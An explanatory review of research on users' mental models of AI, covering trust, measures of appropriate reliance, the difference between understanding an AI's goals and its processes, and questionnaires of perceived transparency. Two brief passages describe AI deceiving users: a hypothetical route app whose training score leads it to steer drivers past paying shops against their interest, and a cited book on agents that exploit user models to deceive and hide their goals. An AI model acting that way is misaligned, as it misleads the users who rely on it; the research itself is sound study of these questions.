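# Users' mental models of AI systems: measuring what people understand of an AI's goals and workings, and how that understanding relates to trust and reliance

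## What are a mental model, trust and reliance?

Anyone who uses an AI system for a while forms a picture of what it is good for, how it gets from a question to an answer, and what its makers intended. Psychologists call this picture a mental model, and people use it to explain and predict what the system does. Researchers in human-computer interaction study mental models because a wrong one can cause harm. A doctor who believes that a diagnostic program works equally well on every patient will accept its mistakes on the patients it handles badly. Whether a better mental model leads to better use is an open empirical question. Studying it requires separate terms for what people believe about a system, how they feel towards it, and what they do with it.

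### Mental models

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads. *Modeling learner-controlled mental model learning processes by a second-order adaptive network model* reproduces a passage in which Craik explained that such a model lets people try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. Craik's example, according to *Reasoning about possibilities*, was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears with a crank that looks nothing like the earth, the moon and the sea but turns the same inputs into the same outputs. More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others independently arrived at the theory that people understand speech and text by building a model whose structure matches the situation as far as possible. Someone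 who hears that the fork is left of the plate and the plate is left of the glass can use such a model to work out, without being told, that the fork is left of the glass.

Donald Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983) found that people's models of the machines they use are "surprisingly meager". Users forget parts of them, confuse similar devices, and have a severely limited ability to "run" a model in their heads. Norman watched experienced users do arithmetic on three kinds of hand calculator while they thought aloud. Only one kind needed clearing before a new problem, but people cleared all of them, often pressing the button several times. This habit didn't match how the machines worked, but it gave correct sums on every calculator and spared people from remembering which kind needed clearing. Doubt about her own model also kept one woman from using a helpful function, the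 calculator's memory, because she was unsure what the clear button would erase.

In Norman's notation, t is the system, C(t) is the accurate conceptual model of it that designers and scientists construct, and M(t) is the user's mental model. Researchers cannot observe M(t) directly, so they reconstruct it from what the user says and does. This reconstruction is C(M(t)). Scoring the accuracy of a mental model therefore means comparing C(M(t)) with C(t), and a clumsy questionnaire can make a good mental model look poor.

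Mental models also differ in depth. A functional mental model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it. A structural mental model adds knowledge of how the system works inside. Most drivers have a functional model of their car, while a mechanic has a structural one. UC Irvine's *Mental models* recommends functional models for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns, and notes that structural models are hard to acquire from use alone. The National Academies report *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* reserves the term "mental model" for the deeper knowledge. By that definition, someone who has only memorised a string of commands for printing a file lacks a mental model of the printing system. To have one, they must be able to work out what an imaginary command would do, and with that ability they can cope with a new task or recover from an error.

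Research on AI advice uses the term "mental model" more loosely. In *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Steyvers and Kumar (2023) define a mental model of an AI as a person's beliefs about it and expectations of what will happen when they use it. They expect people with accurate mental models to be more likely to use the AI correctly. But they leave open whether people form an explicit representation of the AI at all. Some may learn from reward, following the AI more after good results and less after bad ones. If so, their reliance could improve with practice even if their mental model stayed limited.

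### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's advice or letting the system act. Lee and See objected to earlier definitions of trust as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky situation itself, because these confuse trust with other things that change behaviour, such as workload and self-confidence. In their account, a person's beliefs about a system's performance, process and purpose shape their trust in it. Trust then shapes their intention to rely on the system, but they act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

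People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. The size of the gap between trust and reliance varies by study. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated with their tendency to follow its recommendations at r = .425, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

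Lee and See describe how well trust is placed in terms of its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. If a weather forecast is right six days in ten and a farmer plans the harvest as if it were never wrong, the farmer overtrusts it. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with capability. If three translation programs get 60%, 80% and 99% of sentences right and an office worker finds them all "pretty good", the worker's trust has poor resolution, even if it is about right for the 80% program.

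Specificity is the degree to which a person's trust depends on the particular function or moment instead of covering the system as a whole. A driver with highly specific trust lets the car keep its lane on a dry motorway, never lets it park, and takes the wheel back when rain hides the road markings. This driver is close to knowing the car's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

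### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Each piece of advice can end in one of four ways: right advice followed, right advice rejected (underreliance), wrong advice followed (overreliance), or wrong advice rejected. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how these outcomes add up to good or bad decisions. For example, suppose three people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an adviser that is right 75 times, and each follows the advice 80 times.

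| | Spots most wrong advice | Cannot tell right from wrong | Rejects only right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 75 | 60 | 55 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong advice followed | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| **Agreement with the adviser** | **80** | **80** | **80** |
| **Correct final decisions** | **95** | **65** | **55** |

If an adviser is right in 75 of 100 cases, a person with an 80% agreement rate may have followed only 5 of its wrong recommendations or all 25. The person in the middle column follows right and wrong advice at the same rate and makes 65 correct decisions, ten fewer than the adviser would have made alone. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong will not, on average, outperform an adviser that does better than chance.

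Someone who cannot spot the adviser's errors does best to follow all 100 recommendations, which gives 75 correct decisions, yet under this definition the other 25 count as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors are random, people who care about performance should side with whichever party is more accurate. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a pattern that a person could detect. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) go further in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, arguing that the usual definition lacks a statistical grounding. They separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell one case from another. The objection is a good one, and it means that a perfect score on appropriate reliance is often impossible.

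### Answering twice

The four outcomes also don't show whether the advice changed a person's decision, since someone who follows right advice may have known the answer already. To find out, experimenters have participants decide alone, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. This design comes from older research on how people use human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system.

Take the same adviser, right 75 times in 100, and a person whose unaided answers are right 60 times.

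| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Stays right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Stays wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | Switches in 15, holds firm in 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches in 6, holds firm in 4 |

This person agrees with the adviser in 86 final decisions, but in 65 of those the two agreed before any advice appeared. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the reason: nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just thought the same. The 35 disagreements remain, and they yield two ratios:

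- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches. Here it is 15 ÷ 25 = 60%.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person holds firm. Here it is 4 ÷ 10 = 40%.

Schemmer and colleagues tried this out with 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, which the team had picked so that the AI was wrong on half of them. In the group that saw only the AI's advice, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. This means that people stuck to their first answer about 70% of the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to change their answers in general, although the team reads the RSR as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. Another group also saw the words that had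 influenced the AI's verdict. Its RAIR was higher, at 38.87% (p = 0.05), and its RSR was similar, at 69.45%, but average trust ratings barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale).

Both ratios are necessary because the same intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A single pooled score would obscure this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, yet people were no better at catching errors. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

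The two-step design has its own drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real decisions, people see the AI's recommendation from the start and so make no independent first judgment. People may also anchor on their first answer, which could explain some of the stubbornness in the hotel experiment.

### What studies now measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty used a design with two or more steps. The table gives the review's count for each common measure and the result for the person in the 100-decision example. The formulas for switching and for accuracy after disagreement follow *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023).

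| Measure | Result in the example | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 69 of 100 = 69% | 16 |
| Overreliance | 17%, 60% or 84% | 13 |
| RAIR | 15 of 25 = 60% | 10 |
| RSR | 4 of 10 = 40% | 9 |
| Underreliance | 13%, 29% or 40% | 8 |
| Agreement with the AI | 86 of 100 = 86% | 8 |
| Switching to the AI's answer after disagreement | 21 of 35 = 60% | 8 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 19 of 35 = 54% | 5 |

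Overreliance has three values because researchers calculate it differently. In the older practice, researchers count every acceptance of wrong advice, including cases where the person had made the same mistake unaided, which gives 21 of 25, or 84%. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases where the person gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong advice, which gives 6 of 10, or 60%. The formula in the review's appendix divides those same 6 cases by all 35 disagreements, which gives 17%. Underreliance varies for the same reason. Two papers can therefore report very different rates of overreliance for identical behaviour, and their figures are comparable only where the denominators match.

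The counts probably make the field look better than it is, because Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the studies they kept, 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices, and 7 used a simulated AI.

All of these measures also assume that there is a correct answer. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, in which case "overreliance" has no obvious meaning. Raees and Papangelis raise the same problem for generative AI, whose output a user can accept in part, rewrite or argue with, and they found little work on how to measure reliance on it.

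## How does understanding an AI's goals differ from understanding its processes?

Measures of reliance record whether a person followed an AI system's advice, but not what the person knew about the system. Two people can reject the same wrong recommendation for different reasons. One knows how the system reached it and can see that the system lacked a fact. The other knows whose interests the system was built to serve and suspects that the advice benefits someone else.

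Understanding an AI's processes means knowing how it turns inputs into outputs, while understanding its goals means knowing what people built, trained or instructed it to achieve, and for whom. For example, a mechanic could know every component of a car's navigation unit and still not know that its maker sells the driver's location. Goals don't fit clearly into the distinction between functional mental models, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which cover how it works.

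### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind people's trust in automation into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it has worked in the past. Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers developed it.

These bases of trust have counterparts in research on trust between people. A 1995 review by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reduced the grounds for trusting someone to ability, integrity (keeping to principles the truster finds acceptable) and benevolence (having motives that align with the truster's). Rempel, Holmes and Zanna's *Trust in close relationships* (1985) found a similar division among couples, and Shoshana Zuboff found one among workers adapting to new technology. Lee and See match the categories as follows.

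| Automation | People in general | Couples | Workers and new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Predictability | Trial and error |
| Process | Integrity | Dependability | Understanding |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Faith | Leap of faith |

The middle row fits least well, since integrity is a moral quality and an algorithm's suitability is a technical one. Of the 14 earlier accounts of trust that Lee and See classify, five include competence and motives but not process. One of these, from 1953, lists only expertise and the motivation to lie. Perhaps people rarely need a theory of how a doctor's mind works if they know the doctor is competent and means well.

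"Purpose" also covers more than one idea. Lee and See define it as the degree to which people use the automation within the designers' intent, then as the reason for developing it, and they link it to the perception that the trusted party means the user well. These ideas probably coincide in a paper mill or a cockpit, because the designer and the operator both want the plant to run or the plane to land. They differ in a free app funded by advertisers, where someone can use the app exactly as its designers intended and be worse off.

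People also infer one level from another. A shopper who notices that an online store always lists its own batteries first (performance) may suppose that the ranking favors them (process) and conclude that the store built the search page to sell its own goods (purpose). Another shopper can start from the store's interest in selling its own goods, guess that the ranking favors them, and expect to see its batteries first. Both shoppers could be wrong about the ranking, since the store's batteries may be listed first because they sell best. According to Lee and See, trust suffers when such inferences conflict with what people observe or with each other, as when a manager's actions contradict their stated intentions.

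The levels don't come in a fixed order. Rempel and colleagues thought that couples start with predictability and end with faith, and the engineer Bonnie Muir expected the same of operators and machines. In 1996, Muir and Moray found the reverse. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with high faith in it. Lee and See conclude that trust depends on whatever information is available at the time. At the start, the only information is often the maker's account of the purpose.

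However, people can distinguish between the levels when asked. In a study using a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated each basis of trust on a separate scale. Changes in how well the plant ran mostly affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault affected the process ratings most.

### Is trust in motives less fragile?

Lee and See write that trust based on understanding an agent's motives "will be less fragile" than trust based only on its reliability. If this claim holds for AI, it is a strong reason to teach people about a system's goals. But the only study they cite for the claim is the 1985 paper on couples.

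That paper reports a survey of established couples, whose answers separated into predictability, dependability and faith. Faith correlated most strongly with love and happiness. Such a survey shows which feelings go together, but not how trust holds up after a let-down. Forty years later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, its first author, Rempel, called the study "seriously under-powered" and its results preliminary. A dissertation with 605 participants, *The Constructs of Trust in Close Interpersonal Relationships*, reproduced the three components. This supports the classification more than the claim about fragility.

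Later work on couples supports the claim better. Rempel describes a two-year study in which trust rose or fell depending on whether people credited their partner with good motives, even when they felt the partner had behaved badly. How people interpreted a conflict mattered more than what happened in it. In a laboratory study of 82 couples, those with high trust reacted most positively to their partner after recalling an occasion when the partner had let them down.

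Both studies measured the motives people attributed to their partner, which may not have been the partner's real motives. Trust that survives a disappointment may also be misplaced. If an AI's error was a fluke, it makes sense to keep trusting the AI, but if the error came from what its makers wanted, continuing to trust it is overtrust.

The findings on machines that Lee and See collect suggest that trust can also be stable because people know how a machine fails. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Motives played no part in these cases, so applying the claim about motives to AI systems is an extrapolation from marriage and dating. Lee and See advise care with such extrapolations, especially for purpose, because automation has no intentions of its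 own and only embodies those of its designers.

### Four meanings of "the AI's goal"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "goal", which can mean at least four things. A free route-planning app, for example, might earn money from shops that pay it to send drivers past them.

- **Designer's intent** is what the makers want the system to achieve, and for whom. The company wants income from the shops, and enough satisfied drivers to keep the income coming.
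- **Operator's instructions** are what the person using or running the system tells it to do. The driver asks for the fastest way to the station.
- **Training objective** is the formula that scored the system's outputs while it learned, such as the reward function of an AI agent. Suppose the company gave each route points for speed, and more points for every phone that spent a minute near a paying shop.
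- **Predictive aim** is the aim that an observer would attribute to the system in order to forecast its behaviour best. Suppose the app has learned to send drivers through slow traffic lights outside the shops, where phones linger. The best forecast then comes from assuming that it "wants" cars to wait there.

In this example all four differ. Nobody at the company wanted drivers stuck at traffic lights, and no driver asked for it, but the formula rewarded it. A user who had read the company's mission statement, or even its business plan, would not have predicted this.

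### How other frameworks draw the line

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it has a certain design and will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs and desires. For instance, one can predict that a chess program will not take a knight if doing so would mean losing a rook.

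The design stance covers both purpose and process, while the intentional stance covers only the aims people attribute to a system to predict its behavior. The two stances therefore do not match the distinction between process and goals. Someone taking the design stance predicts what an alarm clock will do mainly from what it is for, which is the designer's intent. For more detailed predictions, the same person can consider the gears without leaving the design stance.

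In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, the vision researcher David Marr (1976) listed four "nearly independent" levels for explaining the nervous system: the nature of the computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm, and the hardware. The better-known version has three levels. The course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* illustrate them with a cash register: the top level is the theory of addition, the middle level is the method of adding the last digits first and carrying, and the bottom level is the wires and transistors.

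Marr's top level concerns the problem that a computation solves, which is a goal in a narrow sense. Someone can understand this kind of goal without understanding the process, as when they know that a till adds but not how. But the theory of addition doesn't explain why the shopkeeper bought the till or whether the prices are fair.

Engineers who design displays for military robots needed something more practical. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed three levels of information for a person supervising an autonomous agent:

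1. the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions
2. its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account
3. the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty

Chen and colleagues drew on Lee and See's three bases of trust, but their levels don't match those bases one for one. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017) shows that Level 1 alone contains purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues also use "purpose" differently from Lee and See, who meant the reason for developing a system. In Chen and colleagues' example, an unmanned vehicle's current purpose is to detect threats along a route, which is the mission an operator has given it for the day.

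Operators don't always need every level, and when time is short, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. But the reasoning in Level 2 can expose a bad plan. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) gives an example in which an agent reports that its plan accounts for three constraints, and the operator, who has seen intelligence reports that the agent lacks, tells it to ignore one. To do this, the operator has to see the agent's reasoning and know the mission's purpose.

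Joseph Lyons's 2013 scheme, which Bhaskara also reviews, separates the senses of "goal" more clearly. The "intentional model" covers why people created a robot, the "task model" covers what it is trying to accomplish now, and the "analytical model" covers how it makes decisions. An operator with a good analytical model might know that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors, and would therefore doubt its reports if someone had tampered with the sensors.

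Experiments on agent transparency provide little evidence about the value of knowing an agent's goals, because none of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed compared people who knew the goal with people who didn't. Even the sparsest display in these studies showed the agent's basic plan or status, and the experimenters then added reasoning, predictions or uncertainty. In one study, adding the reasoning raised the rate at which people correctly accepted the agent's recommendations by 11%, to 87%, and adding uncertainty as well raised it only to 89%.

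Researchers in automated planning, where programs work out sequences of actions, write Mᴿ for a robot's actual goals and capabilities and Mₕᴿ for the human's model of them (Kambhampati, 2019, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*). Mₕᴿ resembles M(t) in Norman's notation, except that the robot has to estimate it. If the robot's best plan looks odd under Mₕᴿ, the robot can switch to the plan the human expects or explain itself. Kambhampati treats explanation as "model reconciliation", a search for the smallest set of changes to Mₕᴿ that makes the plan look sensible.

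In Kambhampati's example, a commander directs a rescue robot from a distance, and both start with the same map. The robot then finds debris on the shortest path. It can clear the debris and follow the path the commander expects, or take another path and report that the first is blocked. The commander is mistaken about the map, not the robot's goal. The notation could also represent a mistake about the goal, but because Mᴿ includes both goals and capabilities, a measured gap between Mᴿ and Mₕᴿ doesn't show whether the person has misunderstood the robot's goals or its capabilities.

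| Framework | What counts as the goal | Sense of "goal" | What counts as process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and See | Why designers developed the system | Designer's intent | Its algorithms |
| Dennett, design stance | What the thing is for | Designer's intent | Its design, down to the gears |
| Dennett, intentional stance | The desires that predict its behaviour | Predictive aim | Nothing |
| Marr | The problem that the computation solves | Closest to designer's intent | Algorithm, mechanism and hardware |
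| Chen and colleagues | The agent's current goal | Mostly operator's instructions | Reasoning and constraints |
| Lyons | Why the robot exists, and its current task | Designer's intent and operator's instructions | How it makes decisions |
| Kambhampati | The goals in Mᴿ, and the human's version in Mₕᴿ | Operator's instructions and predictive aim | Capabilities, in the same model |

None of the rows includes the training objective, probably because these frameworks mostly deal with machines whose makers program the task directly. This is a serious gap when a system learns its behaviour from a score.

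### Two users of a route planner

A simpler version of the journey app shows what each kind of knowledge is useful for. Suppose the company wrote the scoring formula by hand. Each route's score is its travel time in minutes minus two for every paying shop on the way, and the app recommends the lowest-scoring route without showing the others.

| Route | Minutes | Paying shops | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
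| Ring road | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| High street | 23 | 2 | 19 |
| Market square | 28 | 3 | 22 |

The app recommends the high street, which costs the driver three extra minutes.

One user of a navigation app knows how its algorithm works. It compares the possible routes, adds up a score for each and picks the lowest, using road speeds that it updates every ten minutes from other drivers' phones. This user assumes that the score measures only travel time. Another user knows that the app favours roads past shops that pay for this, but doesn't know how it searches for routes or where its data come from.

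| Situation | User who knows the algorithm | User who knows the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The app recommends the high street while the ring road is clear | Assumes a jam on the ring road and follows wrong advice | Suspects the shops, takes the ring road and saves three minutes |
| On a trip with no paying shops, a lorry blocked the recommended road two minutes ago | Realises that the data may be out of date, and checks | Sees no reason for doubt and drives into the queue |
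| Roadworks slow the ring road to 25 minutes, so the high street really is fastest | Follows right advice | May suspect the shops again and reject right advice |
| A fourth shop on the market square starts paying | Expects no change | Expects the app to favour the square more, but cannot say whether drivers will go there |

The user who knows the algorithm can catch errors that come from missing or old data, while the user who knows the aim can catch advice that serves the shops. But knowing the aim may also lead the user to see the shops' influence everywhere, and that suspicion can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

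Neither user can work out the last case, because that requires knowing both the search rule and the size of the bonus. A fourth shop would lower the market square's score to 20, still behind the high street, but a fifth would lower it to 18 and send drivers on a route eight minutes slower than the ring road.

In this app, the first user could discover the two-minute bonus by learning more about the process, since the bonus is written into the program. That would be inferring purpose from process, and the user would still have to guess why the bonus was there. A town council, for example, might pay for the same formula to revive its high street. In a system that learned from a score, the program that runs on the phone need not contain the scoring formula. It seems best to count the formula as part of the goal, because it determines which routes are better, and the search as part of the process,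 because it determines how the app finds them.

The roadworks case also shows a weakness of explanations that correct as little as possible. A driver who believes that the app minimises travel time needs to hear only "roadworks on the ring road" for the high street route to make sense. That explanation is true but leaves the driver's mistake about the app's goal uncorrected. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) warn in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent with a model of its user's expectations can also use that model to deceive the user, and devote part of the book to agents that hide their goals.

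### Does software have goals at all?

The objection that software has no goals and merely executes instructions applies only to the predictive aim. It hardly matters for the other three senses of "goal", because the company has its intentions, the driver gave an instruction, and the training formula exists whether or not the app wants anything.

Dennett raises the objection that if having a goal means no more than behaving as though one had it, then even a lectern has goals. One can predict its behaviour exactly by assuming that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett replies that this supposed desire adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Attributing a goal to a chess program does help with prediction. A player who assumes that the program wants to win can narrow dozens of legal moves down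 to a handful of likely ones, and usually has no other practical way to do so.

Dennett argues that goals don't depend on the observer's ignorance, even though a good enough engineer could predict the program from its circuits. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they didn't also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective matter.

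Dennett also argues that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. Research on users needs only the weaker claim that attributing an aim to a system can improve a person's predictions. Experimenters can test this by comparing the predictions with what the system does.

A goal that has predicted a system's behaviour well so far may still fail to predict it in a new setting. The essay *grokking the intentional stance* points out that expecting the goal to hold there requires further assumptions about how the system is built and how it learns. A driver who has watched the journey app for a year may be sure that it favours shops that pay, but still not know whether it does so at midnight, when they are closed. That depends on whether the app's formula includes opening hours.

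## How do questionnaires measure whether people feel they understand a system?

Questionnaires ask people whether they understand a system. The answers measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand it. Asking takes a minute, while comparing people's predictions with what the system does takes longer and requires a set of cases with known outcomes.

In a typical questionnaire, people rate statements, called items, on a scale such as 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and each person's score is their average rating. Some researchers use only one item, but Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, object that researchers then can't check how closely the item tracks the feeling it is meant to measure. With several items, they can at least check whether the answers correlate.

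The usual summary of how well they go together is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

α = k·r ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Ten items with an average correlation of .5 have a Cronbach's alpha of .91, while three such items have an alpha of .75. Researchers usually want at least .70. A long questionnaire can reach that with loosely related items, since 26 items with an average correlation of only .3 have an alpha of .92.

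### Scales from 2000 to 2024

The oldest scale of perceived understanding still in use comes from a trust questionnaire, Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor's human-computer trust scale (2000). The questionnaire has 25 items in five groups, and one group measures perceived understandability. People rate each item from "not at all" to "very much" on a 12-point scale. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* reprint the whole questionnaire, and *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) applied the five understandability items to language models.

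These items are practical. One is "It is easy to follow what the system does", and another is about recognising what to do to get advice next time. A third is about knowing how to use the system to make decisions, even if the person may not know exactly how it works. Someone with a good functional mental model and no structural one could agree with all five.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, designed for systems that explain themselves. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. At a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many were confused by the item about irrelevant details, the only one where agreement meant dissatisfaction,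 and the team dropped it. The reported alpha is .86, but this figure seems to come from those 35 people's judgements of the items rather than from users rating an explanation.

The team then had eight volunteers rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00 (p < .08). Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight people and a result that misses the usual .05 threshold are weak evidence for that. The version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven items with five response options. People rate, for example, whether the explanation of how a tool works "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" or "tells me how to use it".

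The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale (SIPA) is about the system itself, whether or not it offers explanations. It borrows from research on situation awareness, which divides awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. SIPA has two items for each level, under the names transparency, understandability and predictability, and six response options with no neutral midpoint. Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, tried it on 317 users of Germany's Covid contact-tracing app and 230 Spotify users who had just created a radio station from a song. Alpha was .93 and .91. The article prints identical English wording for the standard scale and a plain-language variant, so the German items are the safer guide. In translation, one from each level reads:

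- It was transparent to me which information the system collected.
- It was understandable to me how the collected information led to the result.
- With the information available to me, I could foresee the result.

The Transparency of Robots Scale (TOROS) is much longer. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) wrote 64 items and cut them to 26, each with seven response options. In the first round, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. In the second, 901 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and answered in English, German or Italian. The items form three groups: illegibility ("The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"), explainability ("The robot provides clear explanations for its actions") and predictability ("The robot's next steps are clear to me"). In the second round,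 alpha was between .92 and .95 for each group of items in every language.

### The TechTra Scales

TOROS makes little sense for a search engine, and the Explanation Satisfaction Scale only works when there is an explanation to rate. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents a short questionnaire intended for any technology. It has two versions, so that researchers can compare what people feel they know about a product with what they want to know. Items in TechTra-P, for perception, begin "It seems transparent to me …", and items in TechTra-N, for need, begin "It should be transparent to me …". Both versions use the same ten endings and seven response options.

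Hein and colleagues define transparency as users having the information they want about a product, especially what it is doing, how it reaches its results and why. Transparency therefore depends partly on how much users want to know. For example, someone who knows nothing about their washing machine and doesn't want to know anything about it has no unmet need for information.

The team used earlier research on the questions people have about technology to derive nine facets of transparency: how the product works, why it behaves as it does, how to use it, its performance, its data, what it is doing, error details, usefulness and trustworthiness. They wrote two items for each facet and added three general ones, such as whether the product seems easy to understand. In the first study, 191 people rated both versions of all 21 items for their own washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot such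 as ChatGPT.

The team then chose the final items using statistics, participants' comments and theoretical judgement. They generally kept one item per facet, but kept two each for data and current activity because the items in each pair covered different things. They dropped "What the logic of the technological product is" because people found the wording unclear, and the general items because they gave designers nothing specific to fix. The item on personal data was less closely related to the rest than most, but the team kept it because earlier studies had found that users care about the subject.

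The researchers also dropped both items on errors, partly because "error" means different things for different products and partly because people who have seen no error may struggle to answer. They dropped an item on the product's limitations after a participant pointed out that it made little sense for a washing machine. These cuts suit a questionnaire for all technologies, but they are a loss for research on AI advice, because the item on limitations came closest of the 21 to measuring whether people feel they know the error boundary.

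The table gives the ten items that remained, with "the technological product" shortened to "it", and the average ratings across the three technologies.

| Facet | Item ending | Perception | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| How | how it works | 4.79 | 4.54 |
| Why | why it behaves the way it does | 4.57 | 4.60 |
| How to use | how to use it | 6.00 | 4.68 |
| Performance | how accurately it works | 4.75 | 4.96 |
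| Data basis | what its behaviour is based on | 4.44 | 4.60 |
| Personal data | what personal data it uses | 3.42 | 5.04 |
| Current activity | what it is doing at the moment | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Next activity | what it will do next | 4.59 | 4.46 |
| Usefulness | how it assists me in reaching my goals | 5.48 | 4.66 |
| Trustworthiness | how much I can trust it | 4.31 | 5.03 |

People felt surest about how to use the products and least sure about their personal data, where the gap between need and perception was also widest. The chatbot had the lowest perceived transparency and the highest need for it, and the washing machine had the reverse. How informed people felt was almost unrelated to how much information they wanted (r = −.09), and this was also true in both later studies.

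In the second study, 23 professionals who design or test user interfaces tried the scales on a chatbot. They rated the scales easy to use, averaging 6.04 out of 7, but nine wanted more insight into why people answer as they do, so the team added open questions. One professional warned that people may not know their own needs. Internal consistency (alpha) was .87 for the perception scale and .93 for the need scale.

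In the third study, 73 people interacted with a Pepper robot. It guessed each person's age and identified a plant they held up, and for about half the participants it also explained how it did so. Those who heard the explanations gave an average perception rating of 4.69, against 3.96 for the others (p = .018). The two groups did not differ in their need for transparency. Alpha was .91 for the perception scale and .79 for the need scale.

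### What validation can and cannot show

A reliable scale gives consistent scores, but validation is needed to show whether those scores reflect what the scale is meant to measure. Schrills and colleagues had Spotify users fill in both SIPA and its plain-language variant. Both scales were reliable, with an alpha of about .90 each, yet their scores correlated at only .52, so they shared about 27% of their variation. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the many plain-language items beginning with "I" led people to rate themselves more than the system. People who like technology did score higher on the plain-language variant (a correlation of .33), while the link with the standard version was weak and could have been chance.

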